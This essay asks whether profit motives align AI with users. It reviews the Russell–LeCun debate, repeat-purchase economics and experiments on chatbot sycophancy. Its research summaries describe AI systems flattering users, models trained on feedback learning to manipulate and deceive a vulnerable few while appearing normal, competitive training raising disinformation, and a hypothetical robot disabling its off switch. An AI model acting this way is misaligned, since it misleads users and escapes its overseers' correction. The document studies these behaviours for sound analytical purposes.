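# Forecasts that commercial incentives would align AI with its users' interests

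## The forecast and how it can be tested

The default-alignment forecast is the prediction that ordinary profit-seeking will lead firms to build artificial intelligence that serves its users' interests. Its supporters reason that customers will not keep paying for a product that misleads or harms them, so a company that sells one will lose money until it fixes the problem. Critics reply that companies profit from what customers choose, even when the choice is bad for the customer, and that customers cannot see some of an AI system's possible faults. Computer scientists have argued about this in public since at least 2017. The debate matters for policy because courts and regulators have less to do if the commercial incentive is strong.

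### Ratings, choices and interests

Aligning an AI model means getting it to act on the goals that people really have. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) explained why this is hard with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. Russell used the term "value alignment problem" for stating an objective that does not match what we want.

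Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour through training rather than by writing out an objective by hand. They first train a model to predict text, using enormous quantities of it, and then adjust it using human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, describes the usual procedure. People write sample answers for the model to copy, then compare the model's own answers and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer a higher score the more likely a human rater would be to like it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. For GPT-4, OpenAI added an automated classifier that checked answers against written rules and rewarded the model for answering or refusing appropriately.

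Human judgements help set a model's reward signal, the score that training pushes it to raise, but they are only a small part of the training data. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), estimates that one Anthropic model was trained on about 10¹¹ tokens (fragments of words) of text in the first stage and about 10⁵ human annotations in the second. Barak infers that a model gets its intelligence from the text and that the ratings only shape it. That shaping matters to the forecast because the ratings bring in the developer's idea of a good answer.

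A user's interests are what is good for them on reflection, regardless of what they click, rate highly or return to. Users rate answers in the moment and may have no idea whether an answer is true. Russell gives the example of a person who creeps downstairs at night to take food from the fridge. A robot that read this behaviour literally would conclude that the person wants more midnight snacks. Russell would prefer a robot that understands the motive and, where appropriate, helps the person resist it.

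Companies can easily measure what users choose but can hardly measure what is in their interests. They can track engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, and they can run an A/B test, which shows two versions to random groups of users and compares what the groups do. Any such measure is a proxy for users' interests, and training can raise the proxy while making users worse off. Barak cites a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, from the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, which holds that any objective a system pursues relentlessly enough will eventually diverge from the general well-being. The standard example in chatbots is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their good. An update made ChatGPT sycophantic in 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it.

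Social media had the same problem earlier. In lecture slides from 2020, Russell points out that an algorithm told to maximise clicks can raise them by changing people so that they become easier to predict, although its designers may suppose it will learn what people want. On this account, an algorithm that is better at raising clicks makes the outcome worse.

### Facebook's objectives, 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread from the autumn of 2019 in which Russell and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, set out the two sides. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell answered that a machine can be dangerous without such a drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason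 to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. LeCun thought that only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that only incompetent people would leave themselves no way to add safeguards later.

When another participant, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, Russell said that people do it all the time, for example by maximising clicks on social media. LeCun replied that his employer, Facebook, had "stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years ago" and, about two years before the exchange, had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He added that it had limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared over material straight from publishers. LeCun argued that society needs a way to change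 objectives quickly when problems surface, and that Facebook had one.

Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had dropped the objective because it was the wrong one. He argued that a rich and competent company had made the mistake LeCun said only the stupid would make, by putting a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Russell was glad that the company could reset the system, but he assumed the system was still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation whose own fixed objective was profit.

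LeCun found the story "unremarkable" and said that "when bad side effects emerge, measures are taken to correct them". He suggested both sides could agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He said the remaining disagreement was about the risk that someone will inadvertently build a system that is powerful, badly aimed and impossible to modify.

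The facts LeCun offers show that a company can abandon a profitable measure, but not why Facebook did so. The episode is evidence for the forecast if users were drifting away from a feed full of clickbait, but not if Facebook's managers feared legislators, and LeCun does not separate the two explanations. He treats incentives, contract penalties, regulations and laws as parts of one adjustable objective function. He had made a similar argument in an Axios interview, which Van Winkle quotes in *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*. LeCun said that most companies are "just maximizing profits", and that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, as they will with AI.

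Russell also discussed externalities in the thread, meaning harms that a transaction's price leaves out. Russell argued that governments can measure air pollution fairly well and tax it, so they can correct it unless the polluter is too powerful, but that nobody has a good measure of how far a system has manipulated people's preferences or beliefs. If this is right, governments can't tax manipulation in the same way, and users often won't notice it, so they won't take their business elsewhere.

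### Turbojets and the customer who refuses danger

LeCun stated the commercial argument most plainly in June 2023, when Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed him before a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," LeCun said of machines, and he concluded that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous ones. He argued that carelessness would not produce them by default, and that engineers would not build advanced AI if they found they could not make it safe. As precedents, he said that manufacturers put enormous resources into making turbojets reliable, so passengers fly without worry, and that people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s but gave them up as too dangerous.

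These remarks come closer to the pure form of the forecast than anything else in the debate. The reasoning holds only if customers recognise the danger and it falls on them or on someone the seller must answer to. Jet engines meet both conditions, since a crash is public and kills the people who bought the tickets. The nuclear case is weaker support because much of the danger would have fallen on bystanders. Also, the United States government funded Project Orion, the one project LeCun names, so the project's end is little evidence of what consumers would have bought.

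LeCun acknowledges that turbojets also became safe slowly. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023) that airliners took decades of fine tuning, and the editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. His prediction therefore allows for harm along the way, provided that nobody makes a mistake too large to recover from.

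LeCun holds that demand gives firms a motive to build safe machines, but he also expects the state to check their work. In an April 2023 conversation, recorded in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he opposed any pause in research but supported regulating products that reach the public. He said that cars and aircraft were unsafe at first, that manufacturers and governments gradually added brakes, belts and traffic signals, and that "eventually, you have a regulatory agency". He made the comparison with aircraft again in July 2025, when, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that with careful engineering and regulation, AI would be about as risky as air travel.

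### Safety as a selling point

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the most direct version of the claim that safety sells. "You can't make money if you've had to take your language model down," he wrote, citing the fate of rival chatbots. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, 16 hours after its release, because it had made racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica in November 2022 after three days in which it confidently cited academic papers that did not exist. OpenAI, by contrast, had kept ChatGPT running past 100 million users. The company also reported that after six months of safety work, GPT-4 was, on OpenAI's own tests, 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

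The argument is persuasive for faults like these, which strangers found within hours and posted publicly. It is less persuasive for Bing, another of Belfield's cases. After Microsoft's chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him, Microsoft capped the length of conversations and kept the product online. The essay also urges companies to invest in safety and adds that the European Union and the United States will soon require it, which suggests Belfield did not think profit was already enough of an incentive.

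In *Want to win the AGI race?* (29 March 2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment would be the "binding constraint" on deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He reasoned that a company could not release a system that experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as it could not get approval for a drug with that risk. Even without such fears, he argued, nobody could deploy a future model throughout the economy without assurance that it would obey the law. A solution to alignment might therefore be worth a great deal of money. In a footnote, he adds that a solution would still be enormously valuable if the lack of one blocked deployment in only half of possible futures.

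Aschenbrenner expects the blocking to come mostly from media scrutiny, public attention, pressure from employees, self-regulation and government monitoring, rather than from customers. He predicts a clumsy and intense reaction, and compares it to the lockdowns of 2020, which arrived within weeks of general indifference. He says that companies were "very much not on track" to align superhuman systems, because the methods of the day relied on human supervisors, who cannot judge work they no longer understand. His essay is best read as advice to firms that have misjudged their own interests. He also warns that companies may keep alignment techniques as trade secrets if those techniques become a competitive advantage.

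*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a more recent and more academic statement of the forecast. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI systems, mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". In many cases, they think, the market will give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and regulation should fill the gaps. Gaps arise, they say, because consumers find it hard to assess a product's safety and because a firm that can push the costs of an accident onto others will underspend on preventing it. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all raced to the bottom in this way until regulation made them bear the costs. In their view, safer companies did better in the self-driving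 car industry, but not in social media.

Russell has also appealed to the profit motive. In the TED talk he imagined a domestic robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and sees the cat. It knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat, and the story makes the news. "That one incident would be the end of the domestic robot industry," he said. He concluded that there is a "very strong economic incentive" to get values right long before anyone builds superintelligent machines. Read alongside his 2019 comments, this is a limited claim. Incentives help, especially with a fault as obvious as a cooked cat, which any buyer can recognise and trace to the manufacturer, but Russell never suggests that they are enough.

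Several well-known optimists about AI give other reasons for their optimism. Ben Garfinkel, in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, expects AI to improve gradually, so that small failures will appear before large ones and people will have time to work on them. That would help any forecast that problems will be corrected, but it is a claim about the pace of technology. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* observes that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" is mostly about whether control has an easy technical solution. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) relies on engineers' habit of testing and adjusting what they build, and Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* relies on the claim that software has no wants of its own. None of these four positions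 depends on customers rewarding good behaviour, so none of them is an argument for the default-alignment forecast.

### Forecasts on the other side

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *What failure looks like* in March 2019, some months before LeCun and Russell's exchange. He argued that machine learning helps people get what they can measure much more than it helps them get what they cannot. For example, a system can learn to persuade someone more easily than it can learn to help that person find out what is true. Firms that use such systems to pursue profit would serve consumers well for a while, but would later earn more by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Like LeCun, Christiano expects people to notice when a measure goes wrong and to patch it. He thinks the patches will work for some time, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to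 see what needs patching.

Aschenbrenner's essay drew a similar objection in the online discussion that followed. One reader agreed that companies would spend heavily to avoid another embarrassment like Bing's, but doubted that the money would reach the harder problems. Commercial incentives push a firm to make its system appear to do what users want. Making the system actually do so, even as it grows more powerful, is a different and more expensive task. Training on human ratings until the bad behaviour stops showing might satisfy every customer and still fail on a later model that can deceive its testers. Another reader defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that he had counted on governments, the media and industry standards to go beyond what consumers could detect. That defence preserves his conclusion but gives up the argument that commercial incentives alone would be enough.

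Other critics think competition makes firms less careful. In the 2019 thread, Richard Mallah warned of strong pressures to make money from AI before it was sufficiently safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who spoke against LeCun in Toronto, told Griffiths that "the commercial pressures have just thrown all our wisdom out the window". Companies had connected their models to the internet and taught them to write code, though researchers had long advised against both. Tegmark expected worse to follow, because he thought companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that didn't.

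Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun in 2018, has made both kinds of criticism. In 2019 he observed that a more capable agent can exploit a badly set objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react. At Davos in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), he said that companies were pouring resources into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because "that's where they can make the fast buck". The demand Bengio describes is real, but it is for automation and lower costs, and systems that are useful but unpredictable could meet it.

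Barak takes a position between the camps. He suggests sorting the risks of AI by whether the normal workings of the free market reduce or magnify them. Safety can match the developer's economic interest, be unrelated to it, or conflict with it. He makes the same division for technical progress, which fixes some faults and worsens others. His example of conflict is fairness in automated decisions, since a fair rule can cost money. Different definitions of fairness can also contradict each other.

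Barak also reports an inequality from the computer scientist Zico Kolter that helps locate the boundary. Let *g* be the time a person needs to do a task unaided, *v* the time needed to check the model's answer, and *p* the probability that the answer is right. Someone who always checks, and does the task by hand when the answer is wrong, spends *v* + (1 − *p*)*g* on average. The model saves time if this is less than *g*, which simplifies to *v* < *pg*. Suppose a task takes sixty minutes by hand and the model is right half the time. With a ten-minute check the average is forty minutes, so the model is worth using, but with a forty-minute check it is seventy, which is slower than working alone.

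Barak presents this as a condition for usefulness, but it also matters commercially. Customers who can easily check a model's answers will find its errors in ordinary use and can switch to a better model. When checking isn't worth the effort, people who still use the model are taking its answers on trust. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Medical advice is the usual example.

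### Four tests

The texts above contain several predictions that can succeed or fail separately. The table divides them into four, though none of the forecasters sets out such a list. The strong forecast, that incentives are enough, requires a favourable answer in every row. The weaker claim that incentives help may require favourable answers only on demand and correction, and only in some markets.

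| Test | Question | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand test | Do buyers prefer and pay for AI that serves their interests? | Customers move to the more accurate or honest product, or pay extra for it | Users rate flattery above accuracy, or return more often to a product that harms them |
| Correction test | When a product harms users, does commercial pressure make the firm fix it, and how fast? | The firm repairs the fault soon after learning of it, with users or revenue at stake | The firm knows and waits, or its repair fails and the harm returns |
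| Sufficiency test | Does the fix come without courts, regulators or new laws? | The repair comes before any lawsuit, investigation or bill | The firm acts only after a lawsuit, an official order or a statute |
| Reach test | Does the pressure extend to faults buyers cannot see, and to much more capable systems? | Firms search for hidden faults, and delay products over them, though no customer has complained | Firms repair what customers notice and leave the rest |

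The Demand test comes from LeCun's remark that people will not want dangerous machines, and from Belfield's claim that safety is a competitive advantage. If people's choices are the only evidence of their interests, the test is useless, because every popular product would pass. A fair test needs a separate measure of those interests, such as the accuracy of the answers, the health of the users, or what they think of the product months later.

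The Correction test comes from LeCun's account of Facebook. Three dates matter in each case: when the harm began, when the company learned of it, and when the repair reached users. A company that acts within days of learning about a fault has responded well, even if the fault had been doing damage for a year, but that year counts against LeCun's larger hope that society will catch mistakes in time. The cause of the repair also matters, because a repair that follows cancelled subscriptions is better evidence of commercial pressure than one the company doesn't explain.

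The Sufficiency test is necessary because Aschenbrenner relies on governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators to fill gaps. Press coverage is hard to classify, because it can drive away a firm's customers and also prompt legislators to act. Here, a loss of reputation among customers counts as commercial pressure, but a summons from a legislature does not. Companies also act to avoid lawsuits that nobody has filed yet, so a voluntary repair in a country with active courts is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in *Munk AI debate* (2023). Fires seldom spread through modern cities because fire departments and fire codes stop them, but an outside observer might conclude that fires are not very dangerous. In the same way, if AI turns out well after years of warnings, research and regulation, that will not prove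 that profit alone would have been enough.

The Reach test covers Russell's worry about manipulation that nobody can price, Christiano's worry about measures that fail unnoticed, and the objection to Aschenbrenner that firms will settle for the appearance of good behaviour. Evidence about hidden faults already exists in how much companies spend on problems that bring no complaints, and in whether they hold back a product because of them. Evidence about much more capable systems can only be indirect until someone builds them. The closest substitute is how firms behave when their current models do work that customers cannot check.

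## What makes honesty profitable, and what users reward in experiments

The default-alignment forecast depends on repeat purchases, which give a company a reason not to cheat its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. They imagined a market without courts, in which buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they buy it and managers care only about money. The only penalty for cheating is the loss of future sales. They also assumed that buyers share information at no cost, so all of them know about any cheating by the time they next buy.

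Even under these conditions, competition can make cheating profitable. Suppose rivals push the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. An honest firm then makes no profit from returning customers, so it loses nothing if they leave, while a firm that secretly sells a worse product at the same price makes a one-time profit. Buyers who understand this will refuse to pay extra for promised quality, so nobody will supply it. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms keep their promises only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

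### The repeat-purchase condition

In a simplified version of the argument, a firm sells to the same customers once per period at a price *p*. The honest product costs *h* to supply, and the shoddy one costs a smaller amount, *c*. The discount rate *r* measures the firm's impatience, so a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 1/(1 + *r*) today. If the firm sells the shoddy product, there is a chance *d* each period that customers notice and leave for good.

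An honest firm earns *p* − *h* in every period, and the sum of its discounted profits is (*p* − *h*)(1 + *r*)/*r*. A cheating firm earns more per period, *p* − *c*, but only until its customers leave, so its profits are worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *d*) on average. Honesty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*d*(*p* − *h*) ≥ *r*(*h* − *c*)

The left side is the honest profit margin times the chance of losing it, and the right side is the saving from cheating times the firm's impatience. Klein and Leffler's own model in effect sets *d* at 1, since every buyer hears about a cheat at once. They also let a cheating firm expand its output, which makes cheating more tempting, whereas the condition above holds sales fixed. They note that the price has to be higher still if buyers communicate badly, forget, or are continually replaced by newcomers who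 have not heard.

Suppose an AI subscription costs 20 a month, and a month of service costs the firm 15 if it is careful and 11 if it is not. The margin at risk is 5 and the saving from carelessness is 4. With *r* at 0.1, honesty pays if *d* is at least 0.08, meaning customers have at least an 8% chance each month of noticing and leaving. If the chance is 4%, the careless product is worth about 71 to the firm and the careful one 55.

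A firm that fears being overtaken has less reason to wait for later profits. With *r* at 1, it values next month's profit at half of today's, and *d* must be at least 0.8 for honesty to be profitable. Even a firm that isn't reckless should act as if *r* were 1 if it discounts by 10% a month and sees a 45% chance each month that a rival will take its customers whatever it does. This gives some support to Tegmark's complaint that commercial pressure makes AI companies careless, even if each company would like to be careful.

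The condition also implies that the lowest price at which honesty pays is *h* + *r*(*h* − *c*)/*d*. With the same costs, this price changes as follows.

| Chance per month that customers notice and leave | Lowest price, patient firm (*r* = 0.1) | Lowest price, firm that fears being overtaken (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.40 | 19 |
| 80% | 15.50 | 20 |
| 8% | 20 | 65 |
| 2% | 35 | 215 |

Few people would pay 215 for a service that costs 15 to supply. So when customers rarely notice a fault, raising the price is not a realistic way to make honesty profitable for an impatient firm. For a user who pays nothing, *p* is whatever the firm earns in other ways, such as from advertising or the chance of a later subscription, and that may be very little.

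### Faults that customers miss, enjoy or never suffer

The condition assumes that customers eventually find out when a product is bad, that they dislike it, and that they are the people it harms. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI products.

A product whose faults may never come to light is a credence good, a term introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck) contrasts such goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Car repair is a credence good because a driver whose car works again still can't tell whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. In the repeat-purchase condition, *d* is close to zero for such a fault, so cheating is profitable at almost any price.

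Competition doesn't necessarily solve this. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a market in which customers can search for another supplier but lack the expertise to judge the service they need, before or after buying it. They proved that the model has no equilibrium without fraud. A chatbot's answer to a medical or legal question can be a credence good of this kind, but its answer to a programming question often isn't, since the user can run the code.

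Users enjoy some other faults. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), modelled a person with two sides, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. A platform that can observe only what the person does can't easily tell whether they stay because the content is worth their time or because they can't stop. Unusually, the platform in their model wants to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats engagement as evidence of what people want. A better motive therefore won't fix the problem unless the firm also has a better measure of what users want.

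This weakens the repeat-purchase mechanism in a different way than a credence good does. A user may know that a chatbot flatters them and still come back for more. So *d* has to be the chance that a user notices the flattery, minds it and leaves. If more users leave the honest product than the flattering one, repeat purchases favor the firm that flatters.

Finally, a product can harm people who never bought it. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had it turn photographs of real people into sexualised images and posted them on the social network X. The users got what they asked for, so they had no reason to leave, and the people in the photographs had no subscription to cancel. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It announced a block on such edits of real people only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and Ofcom,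 the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation.

Advertisers and embarrassed users can still put some commercial pressure on a firm in such a case. But the order of events is poor evidence for the forecast, and the firm earned money from the tool after making it a paid feature, while victims continued to complain.

### Taxes and windfalls

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered how customers' preference for safe products, legal liability for harm, and regulation by industry or government might make developers careful. They thought these incentives might still be too weak, because competition to develop AI quickly puts careful developers at a greater disadvantage. Developers then face a collective action problem, in which they might all prefer everyone to take care, but each worries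 about being the only one to do so.

Expected damages enter the repeat-purchase condition by making the careless product more expensive to sell. Suppose a firm in the earlier example expects to pay 3 a month in compensation for every careless subscription. The careless product then costs 14 instead of 11, and an impatient firm with *r* at 1 needs *d* to be only 0.2 instead of 0.8. Liability can therefore make a weak market incentive sufficient, but it also makes it hard to separate the effects of the two when a firm behaves well.

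An "alignment tax" is the extra money or time, or the lost performance, involved in building an aligned system rather than one that is merely useful. In the condition, this is the gap between *h* and *c*. An "alignment windfall" occurs when work on alignment also improves the company's finances within months. If care costs nothing extra, or improves the product enough that customers pay for the difference, the firm has no reason to cheat, even if few customers would notice.

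Training on human feedback is the usual example of commercial incentives improving alignment. Companies paid for it because a model that follows instructions and refuses some dangerous requests is a better product. But human ratings can also teach a model to please its raters, and experiments since 2023 have measured how much this happens and whether customers object.

### Choosing the flatterer

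In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the human comparisons that developers use in training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

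In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else, so a company that checked average behaviour might see nothing wrong. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up clicks from real users, and the next section describes the consequences.

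The experiments that critics cite most often are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

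The researchers then ran two experiments whose plans they had published in advance. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the reverse.

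After talking to the supportive model, people were about 1 point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Participants called the supportive model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many of them couldn't tell when they were being flattered.

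For the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but flattery changed their judgement just as much. The researchers concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem, and called for regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

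These experiments compared a flattering model with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer praise to criticism, which leaves open whether a company offering balanced advice would lose its customers.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. A second pass of the model removed any affirming language from the neutral version's replies. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, whereas a third would have done so by chance.

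Participants who chose the flattering model tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They clearly chose it for something other than the quality of its answers. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and 45% of the participants chose one of the two models that didn't flatter them, which is a large group of potential customers for a company that sells a candid model.

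### A contrary result

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people did not want more flattery than a normal chatbot already gave them. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision after no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

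Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with the extra instruction. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot and chose whether to have the same one or a different one for a future task, and the researchers carried out some of these choices. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a 5-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference is only marginally significant.

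Model quality mattered more. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on the older GPT-4o. As the forecast predicts, people wanted the better product, and extra flattery didn't make them more likely to want it again.

The ordinary chatbot also helped people. Compared with no conversation, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had expected that a sycophantic adviser might instead push people further in the direction they already leaned, as had 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on how far apart people's choices were.

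The more sycophantic version appeared to improve people's accuracy less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always statistically significant. It also raised their confidence in their answers more, so a buyer who judged advice by how confident it made them feel would choose the worse version. People in this experiment still preferred the ordinary version, but only by a small margin.

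The topic of conversation probably explains much of the disagreement with Cheng and Ibrahim. Someone deciding how to invest wants to know what will happen to the money, and gains little from hearing that their instinct is sound. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want support as well as advice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery could do more harm in matters of identity or self-image. Their participants were also less likely to ask for an AI conversation about moral decisions than about other decisions.

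Conlon and Schwardmann also had a different starting point. They compared a somewhat flattering chatbot with a very flattering one, so their results are compatible with people liking some flattery but tiring of too much. They point out that companies may already have set their models to the level of flattery that users prefer.

To see what companies supply, they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Despite competition among these companies, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. However, they found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, and most models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

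### Does the appeal wear off?

A flattering product could still lose repeat customers if people gradually tired of it, and two longer experiments tested whether they do. In their main study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because unearned approval could do harm there.

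Over the weeks, users' sense of being understood grew faster with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no worse.

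The loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. The more important result for the forecast is that dropout rates did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Nearly 16% of chatbot users dropped out before the end. Paid volunteers have a reason to finish that ordinary customers don't, so these rates are only a rough guide to who would cancel a subscription.

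*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set how hard the chatbot tried to befriend the user at five levels, much as a drug trial sets doses. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it.

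In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points because people had grown bored with the friendly versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the friendly versions more helpful. But they reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations with the friendly versions ended, and this sadness grew faster than it did with the cold ones.

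Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people with an addiction can keep wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a mild form of this pattern. If they are right, declining enjoyment won't necessarily make customers leave. They also warn that developers who train on people's immediate preferences will overestimate how much users will like a friendly model later. Four weeks of conversation produced no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

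Users in both trials kept wanting the product, but Ibrahim's participants felt increasingly understood, whereas Kirk's felt less understood each week, with a faster decline for the friendlier versions. The difference might come from the models, or from the distinction between agreeing with someone and trying to befriend them. In Kirk's trial, appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, which supports the idea that people prefer moderation. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately friendly by the same measure.

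Outside the laboratory, users are divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions among ChatGPT users and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them. Some users described losing confidence in their own work when they realised the chatbot's praise meant nothing, while others valued its support as a kind of therapy. People who post about a product aren't typical customers, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many would leave.

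### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

In the experiments above, researchers chose how the models behaved, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, let competition shape that behavior. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played twenty simulated people, who compared two versions of each message and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winners, while telling them to remain truthful.

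The trained models usually won more often, and their messages usually became less honest. In the best-known result, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Qwen's win rate in comparisons rose 7.5 points. Llama's disinformation rate fell in the same test, from 7.78% to 5.53%.

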